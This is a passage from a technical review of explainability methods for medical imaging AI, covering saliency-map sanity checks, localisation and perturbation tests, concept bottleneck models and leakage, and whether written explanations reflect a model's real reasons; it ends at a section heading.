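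Defenders of saliency maps have pointed to this sensitivity to test conditions. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks*, each image contained a digit and a shape, and the networks learned to name only one of them. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the named object, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including Integrated Gradients, responded to scrambling. Grad-CAM has also passed on more recent medical models. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) scrambled only the last layer of two chest X-ray networks. The correlation between maps made before and after scrambling was 0.03 for a convolutional network and −0.13 for a vision transformer.

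A method that clearly fails the test cannot explain the model's weights, because its maps don't depend on them. Passing is much weaker evidence. A method that turned the weights into meaningless patterns would pass easily, since different weights would give different patterns.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Localisation tests check whether the map highlights the disease. Arun and colleagues used two public sets of chest X-rays, with 246 pneumothorax cases and 601 pneumonia cases in the test sets. They treated each pixel's value on the map as a prediction that the pixel lay inside the experts' outline or box, and scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. They averaged all the outlines in the training and validation data into one mask and used it for every patient as a low benchmark. They also trained separate networks to find the abnormality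 directly, as a high benchmark.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to localise | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Of the eight methods, only XRAI located disease significantly better than a mask that ignores the patient's X-ray. But XRAI failed the scrambling test on both datasets, which puts it among the worst at reflecting the network's weights. Arun and colleagues sensibly recommend a localisation network for locating disease, but such a network does not explain the classifier's score.

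They also measured repeatability, by training the same architecture twice and comparing the maps, and reproducibility, by comparing maps from two different architectures. On a scale where 1 means identical, XRAI had the best repeatability for pneumothorax among the saliency methods at 0.64 and SmoothGrad the worst at 0.18, while two copies of the localisation network reached 0.98. If repeatability is low, a hospital could see different heat maps after a software update even if the predictions hardly changed. Those maps could still be faithful, because two networks can reach the same accuracy using different cues.

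*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) added a comparison with human performance. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten findings on a test set of 668 X-rays from Stanford, and three other radiologists marked the same findings independently. The team scored seven saliency methods and the second group of radiologists on overlap with the reference outlines and on hit rate, which is how often the single most highlighted point fell inside the reference outline.

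Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121, the architecture of CheXNet, generally did best. On average, its overlap with the reference was still 24% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the hit rate was 66% lower, and the method generally did worse on small or irregularly shaped findings. This is consistent with Grad-CAM's coarse grid. For consolidation, lung tissue filled with fluid or other material, the map's overlap was more than twice the radiologists', but this reflects the difficulty of outlining consolidation as much as the quality of the map. Even for enlarged hearts, where the radiologists' overlap with the reference was highest, it was only 0.72.

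Newer architectures have not closed the gap with radiologists. On 520 findings from the same Stanford collection, Chapagai and colleagues measured a Grad-CAM hit rate of 58% for a convolutional network and 38% for a vision transformer, compared with 89% for radiologists. Grad-CAM may be a poor choice for transformers. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) compared it with last-layer attention and with a method that passes relevance scores back through all the layers, using boxes that medical experts had drawn on 50 images from each of four datasets. For breast tumours on MRI, in a model pretrained without labels, the hit rates were 10% for Grad-CAM, 52% for attention and 40% for the relevance method. Grad-CAM also came last in most of the other comparisons.

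*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested several kinds of saliency map on three versions of MedGemma, a medical vision-language model. MedGemma is a foundation model, meaning a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks. No map placed more than 22% of its heat inside the radiologists' outlines. The paper contrasts this with ordinary X-ray classifiers, but only 21% of the heat fell inside the outlines for its DenseNet control, so the low share is not limited to foundation models.

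### Why overlap does not measure faithfulness

Poor overlap can mean that the map is wrong, or that it faithfully shows a network relying on something else, such as a chest drain. Saporta and colleagues concede that they cannot tell from their results which is the case. Their network detected tubes and other support devices very well, with an AUC of 0.97, but Grad-CAM's hit rate for the devices was only 36%. Either the map was wrong or the network recognised patients with devices by some other feature.

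Good overlap is also ambiguous. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a hypothetical network that detects fractures. One saliency method highlights the bones, and another highlights the laterality marker, the letter that shows which side of the body is on the image. A radiologist would prefer the first map, and it would score higher against expert outlines. But if the network relies on the marker, only the second map is faithful. The same paper notes that radiologists outline the whole of an enlarged heart, whereas a network may need only its edges. A faithful map would then score lower because it leaves out the middle.

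The saliency method that best matches a lesion may not be the one that best shows what the model used. In *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025), a study of foot ulcers, Grad-CAM matched the wounds more closely than attention rollout, but rollout scored better on faithfulness, which the researchers tested by hiding or restoring the highlighted pixels. A team that chose its method by overlap alone would have picked the less faithful one, although the difference in faithfulness was small and needed 200 images to reach statistical significance.

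Researchers still sometimes report localisation as explainability. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* compares a new transformer with an older convolutional network, partly by asking a radiologist where each network's saliency maps pointed. The older network's maps highlighted a slice containing the lesion in 37 of 150 cases and never highlighted the lesion's core. This shows that the maps located lesions poorly, but it does not show whether they identified what the network used to make its predictions.

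### Hiding the highlighted pixels

Perturbation tests measure faithfulness more directly, because they check whether the highlighted pixels affect the model's confidence. A deletion test hides the image piece by piece, starting with the most highlighted part, and runs the model again after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so a small area under the confidence curve is good. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most highlighted parts first, so a large area is good. Researchers also need to hide pixels in random order for comparison. If hiding the most highlighted tenth of an X-ray lowers confidence from 0.91 to 0.40, but hiding a random tenth lowers it to 0.42, the highlighted pixels affect the model little more than random ones do.

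An X-ray with black squares on it is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to a square's sharp border or unnatural brightness. The score can then fall even if the hidden tissue did not matter. As with occlusion, the network may also process the filler as anatomy, so the score can stay high even when the tissue did matter.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the breast MRI study, describes several attempts to solve this problem. Hooker and colleagues removed the highlighted pixels from the images and retrained the network, so that altered images were no longer unfamiliar to it. Several saliency methods did hardly better than random rankings. But the retrained network may learn to use cues that the original did not use. A later test, ROAD, fills the gaps with values that keep the image closer to the training data. Transformers allow a neater solution, attention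 masking, which stops the other tokens from taking in information from the hidden patch, so the patch needs no filler.

Researchers do not always accept the results of these tests. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* measured how well a chest X-ray model predicted from the highlighted parts alone. A random mask scored 0.683, while Grad-CAM scored only 0.594. The paper advises caution with the measure, partly because Grad-CAM's maps had looked more focused to the researchers. Caution may be right, given the problem of unfamiliar images, but this reason uses the maps' plausibility to dismiss the result of a faithfulness test.

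To test the foundation model MedGemma, Sadanandan and Behzadan hid each of 256 squares of an X-ray in turn and recorded how much the model's answer shifted. Hiding the squares with the most attention did not have the largest effect. The correlation between attention and effect ranged from −0.05 to −0.17 on one dataset and was about 0.06 on another, so attention was nearly useless as a guide to which squares mattered. A second foundation model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time. No heat map can show which region such a model used, because it hardly used the image. The DenseNet control narrowly passed an insertion test, scoring 0.690 against 0.666 for a random order.

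### The breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen tested how much the evaluation of a saliency method depends on the test used. They trained a transformer on 792 scans of single breasts to classify each as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 scans for testing. They ranked the patches of each scan with seven saliency methods, then hid the patches in steps of 5% using black, white, the lowest intensity in the scan, or attention masking. The deletion scores below are areas under the confidence curve, so lower is better. Grad-SAM, one of the methods, weights attention by the gradients of the chosen class.

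| Order of hiding | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method was clearly better than hiding patches at random, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. The "black" value lay far outside the range of intensities in the test scans, so the patches probably confused the model wherever they were placed. With attention masking, the same maps did clearly better than hiding patches at random. A researcher who tried only black patches might conclude that none of these maps was faithful.

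Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods changed with the type of patch, but Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout took the first two places every time, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. Under attention masking, they tied on the full deletion test. Rollout scored slightly better over the first 30% of patches, and Grad-CAM scored slightly better on insertion (0.637 against 0.621).

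The study's other main finding is that Grad-CAM lost its lead over last-layer attention when its maps were no longer specific to one diagnosis. Last-layer attention and ordinary rollout produce maps that mix the evidence for all the diagnoses, which puts them at a disadvantage in a deletion test. The test tracks the confidence in one diagnosis, and hiding a patch that supports "benign" may raise the confidence in "malignant". To compare the methods on equal terms, the team averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three diagnoses. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, well behind last-layer attention (0.407) and close to a random order (0.512). Much of its original lead seems to have come from explaining a specific diagnosis, but the averaged version also used absolute gradients instead of discarding negative values, which may account for part of the change.

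A reader could not have inferred this ranking by looking at the maps. In the malignant case the study illustrates, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion. Grad-CAM's map was more diffuse than the others, even though Grad-CAM scored among the most faithful methods.

The classifier was mediocre, with 57% accuracy over the three classes and an AUC of 0.81 for malignant cases. The test is still valid, since a faithful map should reflect a mediocre model too, but the ranking may not carry over to other models. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, also favour Grad-CAM, reporting that it beat gradient attention rollout on all four of their transformers. In their own tables, however, rollout had the better deletion score on two of the four, for both blood cells and breast ultrasound. Outside medicine, *Architecture-Aware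 Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found that Grad-CAM on a small transformer was no better than random, with a deletion score of 0.492 against 0.480. Ordinary rollout did better on the same model, at 0.221. Developers therefore have to test the method on the actual model, preferably with more than one way of hiding patches.

### Small changes to the image

Several research groups have found that changes too small to see can alter a saliency map, and Adebayo and colleagues cite two groups that manipulated maps deliberately. To see how this can happen, suppose a model's score includes the term 0.001 × sin(1000x), where x is the brightness of a pixel. This term never moves the score by more than 0.001, but its gradient, cos(1000x), can swing from 1 to −1 when x changes by about 0.003. Someone who knew the model could search for a tiny change to the X-ray that kept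 the score at 0.91 but moved the highlighted area from the chest drain to the edge of the lung.

In this example the gradient map is accurate both before and after the change, because the gradient itself changes sharply. But a radiologist reads the map as a stable account of what supports the diagnosis, which a gradient at a single point does not provide. SmoothGrad would average out most of the ripple, which is an argument for using it even though its maps localise disease poorly.

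### Where Grad-CAM is exact

The best case for Grad-CAM comes from the arithmetic of networks like CheXNet. These networks average each of the last layer's feature maps over the whole image and then compute the score as a weighted sum of the averages. All the gradients within a feature map are therefore equal, and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging them. As Chapagai and colleagues explain, the map before ReLU, leaving aside a constant scale factor, then satisfies

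Σ M(cell) = N × (z − b)

where N is the number of cells, z is the score before the sigmoid and b is a constant called the bias. If z is 2.3, which the sigmoid turns into 0.91, and b is −1, the cells average exactly 3.3. The map divides the score among the cells without any approximation, apart from the negative values that ReLU removes.

This makes the map faithful to the last step of the calculation, but the map does not show what produced the values in each cell. A late-layer cell draws on a much larger area of the X-ray than the square it covers on the overlay. The map also does not show whether the evidence was good. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest for each finding the networks reported. The convolutional network's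 maps were about as concentrated for false alarms as for correct findings, because false alarms usually came from strong evidence inside the chest too.

Their measure is coarse, since a map that highlights the wrong part of the lung still counts as concentrated on the chest. A finer measure might detect more errors. But the model's confidence was better at detecting errors than this measure was. In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's reported findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps reduced this to 50%, and keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced it to 42%.

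## Can a model's decision be explained in clinical concepts?

Concept-based explanations name the clinical features behind a model's decision, such as "irregular border" for a mole or "bone spur" for a knee, while saliency maps only show where the evidence is in the image. Developers can look for concepts inside a trained network, build a network that must compute its diagnosis from concepts, or have another AI model supply the concepts. All three methods produce numbers labeled with clinical terms, but the numbers may not measure the concepts they are labeled with.

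### Looking for a concept in a finished network

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which works on networks not trained on concepts. The user defines a concept by collecting examples of it. For "blue-white veil", a hazy film over part of a mole that can indicate melanoma, the user would collect photographs of moles with a veil, and random photographs for contrast. In one test, 30 images per concept were enough.

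The software runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer. It then fits a linear classifier, which is a flat boundary with the veil examples on one side and the random images on the other. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the veil examples, is the concept activation vector *v*. For each image *x* with the diagnosis in question, the software calculates how the score would respond to a small step in this direction:

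S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the image's activations at the chosen layer, and h for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score before the sigmoid. Suppose the layer has only two activations, the gradient ∇h is (0.5, −0.2) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so the score rises slightly as the activations become more veil-like. The TCAV score is the share of images for which this happens:

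TCAV = (images with S(x) > 0) / (all images with the diagnosis)

If S is positive for 80 of 100 melanomas, the TCAV score is 0.8. This score is a global explanation of how the network treats melanomas. It depends only on the sign of S, so a sensitivity of 0.14 counts as much as one of 14. It also has the same saturation problem as pixel gradients, because both measure the effect of a very small change.

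Even a set of unrelated images produces a vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues refit each one against many different random sets, typically 500, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of a photo classifier, this test removed a false finding that "dotted" mattered for zebras. But with 500 runs, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. The concept would count as significant even though it raises the class score for barely half the images.

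The best evidence that TCAV reflects what a network uses comes from an experiment with photographs that had captions written on them. Kim and colleagues trained several networks on these photographs, then estimated how much each relied on the captions by testing it on photographs without them. The TCAV scores closely matched these estimates. Fifty people who were shown saliency maps identified whether the caption or the picture was more important 52% of the time, about as good as guessing. However, many clinical concepts are harder to tell apart than a caption and a picture.

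The medical example was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for concepts that doctors associate with that grade and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the network was also sensitive to aneurysms that normally indicate a higher grade, which is consistent with its tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The agreement with doctors' concepts is weaker evidence than it seems because those concepts included scars from laser treatment, which, like a chest drain, show that a doctor has already found and treated the disease.

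The doctor who reviewed the results wanted to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight for grade 1, but TCAV offers no way to do this.

### Building the concepts into the model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a design that does allow such changes. The first part of a concept bottleneck model predicts concepts from the image, and the second part computes the diagnosis from those predictions alone. Developers can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to one unit per concept and training each unit to match experts' labels for its concept.

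Suppose a model for moles uses two concepts and the following formula:

logit = 2 × (irregular border) + 1.5 × (blue-white veil) − 2

The first part of the network gives a mole 0.9 for irregular border and 0.2 for blue-white veil. The logit is 1.8 + 0.3 − 2 = 0.1, which the sigmoid converts to a melanoma probability of about 52%. This sum is the explanation, with the border contributing 1.8 and the veil 0.3. If a clinician sees an obvious veil and changes its score from 0.2 to 1, the logit rises to 1.3 and the probability to about 79%. If the clinician instead judges the border regular and sets its score to 0, leaving the veil at 0.2, the probability falls to about 15%.

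Koh and colleagues tested the idea on 36,369 knee X-ray records. The models predicted osteoarthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists had graded, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. The table gives the typical error on that scale (root mean squared error; lower is better).

| Model | How the second part learns | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | From the radiologists' concept labels | 0.435 |
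| Sequential bottleneck | From the finished first part's predictions | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | Together with the first part | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 0.441 |

In grading knee osteoarthritis, the bottlenecks lost no accuracy, and the sequential one needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On photographs of birds, however, the best bottleneck misclassified 19.9% and the ordinary network 17.5%. The design suits knee osteoarthritis unusually well because radiologists grade it using these same concepts. By contrast, a biopsy determines whether a mole is a melanoma, and any list of visible signs may omit something that predicts the result.

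Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the radiologists' labels. Replacing two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No clinicians took part, though dermatologists did in later trials of concept explanations. A real clinician would have to notice which concepts were wrong and would sometimes correct them wrongly, so 0.3 is an optimistic figure.

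Correcting concepts can also make the diagnosis worse. Joint training minimizes the diagnosis error plus λ times the concept error. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01, giving the concepts little weight, replacing predicted concepts with true ones made the diagnosis slightly worse. The units still had their clinical names, but the second part of the model had learned to use their values in some other way. The independent bottleneck did best once all ten concepts were corrected, because its second part had learned from true values. For a hospital that expects clinicians to make corrections, this advantage probably outweighs the slightly higher error without corrections.

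The same experiments suggest that looking for concepts after training works less well. Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the ten knee concepts from the ordinary network's activations, much as TCAV does. The typical concept error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. A network trained only on the diagnosis may not contain a clean direction for "bone spur".

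### Concepts without manual labels

Labeling ten concepts in each of 36,369 records requires more than 360,000 labels. Koh and colleagues point out that this may add little work when doctors have to look at the images anyway, but most medical datasets contain little beyond the diagnosis.

MONET, short for medical concept retriever, automatically labels skin images with concepts. Researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford trained it on more than 100,000 dermatology images with accompanying text from articles and textbooks, according to the Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024). Training moves each image close to its own text in a shared numerical space and pushes mismatched pairs apart. To score a new photograph for "ulcer", the software measures how close the photograph is to that word in the space. Users can add a concept by typing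 it, even one unrelated to disease, such as the orange stickers that dermatologists place beside some moles.

Dermatologists confirmed that the highest-scoring images showed the right concepts, and MONET did about as well as models trained on small sets of manual labels, which is a modest standard. In an early version of the work, its average AUC across 21 skin concepts was only 0.77. A bottleneck model that used such scores to predict melanoma still reached an AUC of 0.89. This may be because textbooks mention signs and diagnoses together, so a mole could score high for "blue-white veil" partly because it looks like a melanoma in other ways. That would raise the model's AUC even though its explanation would be wrong.

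Image-text models now cover more of medicine. SmartX Lab's *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision–Language Pre-training* (2026) presents ConceptCLIP, a model trained on 23 million combinations of images, text and concept terms across many types of scan. In *Beyond Explanation* (2026), Thapa, Quest and colleagues used a similar model, BioMedCLIP, to add a concept bottleneck to existing networks. They fitted a linear map from each network's features to BioMedCLIP's shared space, predicted concepts there and trained a new final layer on those concepts. They also used the concepts to repair errors.

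For ovarian ultrasound, the 34 concepts came from clinical records. With the concept bottleneck, accuracy on the main test set fell from 0.890 to 0.850, or about seven more errors among 164 samples, though it is described in the paper as preserved. The AUC barely changed (0.920 against 0.916), and accuracy on a harder second set rose from 0.730 to 0.740. On 1,000 chest X-rays, the bottleneck was more accurate than a simple classifier on the original features (57.0% against 53.7%). The concepts for these X-rays came from radiology reports, which describe a whole examination, so a finding mentioned in a report may not be visible in the particular image the network receives.

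Sparse autoencoders don't even need a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a network's internal representation of an image, *x*, from a large stock of directions dⱼ:

x ≈ b + Σ aⱼdⱼ

The constant b is the same for every image, and aⱼ is how strongly feature *j* is active. Training penalizes active features, so each image uses only a few. Ideally, each feature then responds to one recognizable thing. A person names each feature after looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

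*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to MedCLIP, the chest X-ray network whose shortcuts Pedersen and colleagues studied. The autoencoders' individual features were easier to interpret than MedCLIP's original ones, by measures that included automatic naming with MedGemma. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies the same technique to a model that handles both images and text. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) report that ten features recovered up to 87.8% of the full representation's performance on downstream tasks.

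This suggests that developers could build a small bottleneck from discovered features. But in these studies a language model supplies the names, and a name is only a hypothesis about what a feature responds to. A feature named "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) might respond to the portable X-ray machines that hospitals use for patients too ill to stand. Accurate reconstruction neither rules this out nor shows that a classifier uses the feature. To test whether it does, researchers have to switch the feature off and see whether the diagnosis changes.

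### Scores that carry extra information

The most studied problem with bottlenecks is leakage, which means that concept scores carry information about the diagnosis that the concepts themselves do not. Suppose the mole network has learned to score irregular borders at 0.95 when the mole is also ulcerated and 0.75 when it is not. Both scores mean "irregular", but with the veil at 0.2, the melanoma probability is 55% with the ulcer and 45% without it. The explanation attributes this difference to the border, although it is caused by ulceration, which is not in the formula.

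*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage with artificial data in which the concepts contain no information about the label, so a model that relied only on the concepts would be right half the time. Bottlenecks with soft scores, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, were still highly accurate. When the researchers rounded each score to yes or no, accuracy fell to nearly 50%.

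High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) explains, and leakage does not reduce the accuracy of the diagnosis, so ordinary testing misses it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes measuring it with information theory. In the form that *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses, the leakage from one concept is

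CTL = max(0, I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y))

where ĉ is the predicted concept, c the true concept and y the diagnosis. H(y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis, and I is how much of it the concept removes. If the true veil labels remove 20% of the uncertainty about melanoma and the veil scores remove 25%, the leakage is 0.05. A companion measure compares pairs of concepts in the same way. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both for four designs, each trained once.

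| Design | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings (several numbers per concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model looks best only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts leak almost nothing but also explain almost nothing. Low leakage does not guarantee accurate concepts either. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that a concept predictor can be unfaithful without leaking, and that a final classifier can exploit leaked information even when the concept predictor is faithful.

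Rounding the scores is the simplest remedy, but it loses some legitimate information. The example mole's scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 1 and 0, and a border that scores 0.51 counts as much as one that scores 0.99. The method in the 2022 paper makes many rounded predictions, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and averages the results. This kept accuracy near 50% on the artificial data, whereas averaging soft scores still leaked information. Even rounded scores can carry hidden information, since a network could wrongly give the veil a score of 1 whenever it detects an ulcer.

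Independent training prevents leakage by training the second part only on experts' labels, so it cannot learn a code hidden in the scores. On the knee X-rays, this raised the error from 0.418 to 0.435. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains the two parts together but adds a penalty for leakage to the training objective, and reports a drastic reduction. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) restricts the architecture so that the malignancy score is a function of six concept probabilities only, and each concept has its own separate group of channels inside the network. The paper presents this as a guarantee about what the model can depend on, which concerns faithfulness, and makes no claim about plausibility.

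Much of this evidence comes from artificial data. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) say in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that their measure still has to be applied to real datasets. Not everyone wants to remove leakage, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) shows. If the list of concepts is incomplete, leaked information may keep the diagnosis accurate. But a score of 55% that is due to an undisclosed ulcer is still a false explanation for a clinician who reads the scores as reasons.

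### Correlated concepts and the wrong part of the image

Moles with a blue-white veil often also have an irregular border, so a network can partly infer one from the other. Corrections then work less well than the formula suggests. If the network scored border irregularity too low because it missed the veil, that score does not change when a clinician corrects the veil score.

TCAV has the same difficulty, because related concepts produce vectors that point in similar directions. Kim and colleagues address this with a relative vector, which they fit between examples of one concept and examples of its competitors instead of random images. The diabetic retinopathy results used such vectors. A relative vector can separate "veil" from "irregular border", but its meaning depends on which competitors the user included. For bottlenecks, *CBM-Bench* measures purity, which is how much better a true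 concept matches its best predictor than its second-best. Purity can show that two units share a concept, but measuring it does not separate them.

A concept score can also depend on the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that bottlenecks used regions irrelevant to the concept, even in datasets without shortcuts that would reward this. A veil score, for example, might depend on the skin next to the mole. Using the surroundings can make concept predictions more accurate, but the paper argues that it blurs the separation between concepts and diagnosis, and that the accuracy may not hold at another hospital.

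*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) trains the model on images in which annotators marked the region of each concept. For regions smaller than 1% of the image, its maps hit the right place 83.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% to 52.1% for three competing bottlenecks. The advantage shrank sharply when the researchers removed the training on regions. The largest gains were on photographs of birds and everyday objects. In medicine, experts would have to outline every concept as well as label it, which makes the labelling problem worse. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) tries to avoid manual concept lists by having a language model write concepts that name a part, such as "black beak". However, some clinical concepts have no small region to mark, such as asymmetry, which is a property of the whole mole.

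### Badly chosen examples and missing concepts

TCAV defines a concept by example images, so bias in the examples can carry over into the concept vector. If all the veil photographs came from one clinic, the vector might partly represent that clinic's camera. The t-test would not reveal this, because its 500 runs change only the random images. Researchers can check for such problems by ranking other images by their similarity to the vector and inspecting the closest matches. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, so the vector had captured something about clothing.

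*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) changes how the vector is made. A separately trained segmentation model cuts the concept out of each image, which removes most of the background. The vector is the average activation of these cut-outs minus the average for cut-outs of other concepts. ConEx uses averages because earlier work found that fitted boundaries are sensitive to outliers and to which examples the user selects. It performed well on everyday photographs. For moles, it would need a segmentation model that can find a blue-white veil, and any errors in the cut-outs would affect the vector.

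Choosing better examples does not help when a concept is missing from the list. In the melanoma formula, a mole with a regular border and no veil gets a logit of −2, or a probability of 12%, even if it has doubled in size in a month. A mole with both signs at their maximum gets 82%, whatever else the image shows. Koh and colleagues discuss adding a direct connection from the image to the diagnosis, so that the model can use evidence outside its list. This can restore accuracy, but the direct connection may also respond to the veil. Setting the veil to 0 would then remove only part of its effect, and the sum would no longer fully explain the prediction.

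### Auditing concept scores with ConceptSMILE

Many things can go wrong between an image and a concept score, so *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing any system's scores from the outside. Like LIME, the method blacks out random combinations of image segments (about seven per image), but it records the change in each concept score rather than in the diagnosis. If a score is faithful to the image, it should change more when more of the relevant area is hidden.

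The audit tested two systems on 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four public datasets, for three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. MedSAM outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL is a general vision-language model that answered fixed questions about the same concepts. The audit also measured how much of the explanation stayed the same after a date or a hospital-style logo was added to the photographs, with 1 meaning all of it. The ranges below cover the four datasets.

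| System and concept | Correlation between hidden evidence and score change | Overlap after adding a date | Overlap after adding a logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, lesions | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.43 to 0.60 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| MedSAM, vessels | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.66 to 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.43 |
| MedSAM, optic disc | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.45 to 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, lesions | 0.18 to 0.45 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
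| Qwen2.5-VL, vessels | 0.58 to 0.71 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.43 to 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, optic disc | 0.17 to 0.38 | 0.43 to 0.67 | 0.43 to 0.67 |

Neither system was reliable for every concept. Qwen2.5-VL's vessel scores followed the evidence on all four datasets, but its lesion scores showed no statistically significant link to the lesions on any of them. The lesion explanations also hardly changed when a date appeared on the photograph. Mollapour and colleagues count this stability as a strength, but it is only reassuring for a concept that has already passed the faithfulness test, because a score that barely depends on the image will also barely react to a date.

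The audit is coarse because it divides each photograph into only seven segments. A single segment can contain a small lesion, several vessels and much healthy retina, so hiding it does not isolate the effect of any one of them. The black patches may also confuse the models, as they did in the breast MRI study. Mollapour and colleagues also had to leave out Google's Gemini because thousands of altered retinal images appeared to trigger Google's usage restrictions.

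The audit involved no clinicians or diagnostic model, so it tested only whether concept scores follow the image, not whether a diagnosis follows the scores. In a simple bottleneck like the melanoma formula, anyone can check the step from scores to diagnosis with a calculator. But a deep network still produces scores such as "irregular border, 0.9" from the image, and the bottleneck doesn't explain how.

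## Are written explanations the model's real reasons?

A radiologist's screen shows "pneumothorax, 0.91" with a sentence underneath: "A pleural line is visible on the right with no lung markings beyond it." Three different kinds of system could have produced this. One model may have learned to output a score and a reason together. A separate language model may have received the score and written a justification for it. Or a vision-language model may have written out its reasoning before giving its answer, a technique called chain of thought. What a reader can learn about the score from this sentence depends on which system wrote it.

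### Reasons learned from reports

To train a model that writes a reason beside its prediction, developers need images with both a diagnosis and a written reason, often from radiologists' reports. Training then minimizes something like

(error in the diagnosis) + λ × (error in the text)

where the text error is large if the model gives a low probability to the words the radiologist wrote. Nothing in this sum rewards text that matches the way the model computed its score. If most training X-rays with a pneumothorax also show a chest drain, the drain alone can raise the score and also make "a pleural line is visible" the most probable sentence. The text and the score then agree because both depend on the same shortcut.

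In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, after removing the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations in visual terms, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations. Because the model never received an X-ray, these explanations cannot faithfully describe what it found in one, and they reflect only what people usually write in answer to such questions.

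### A second model as the writer

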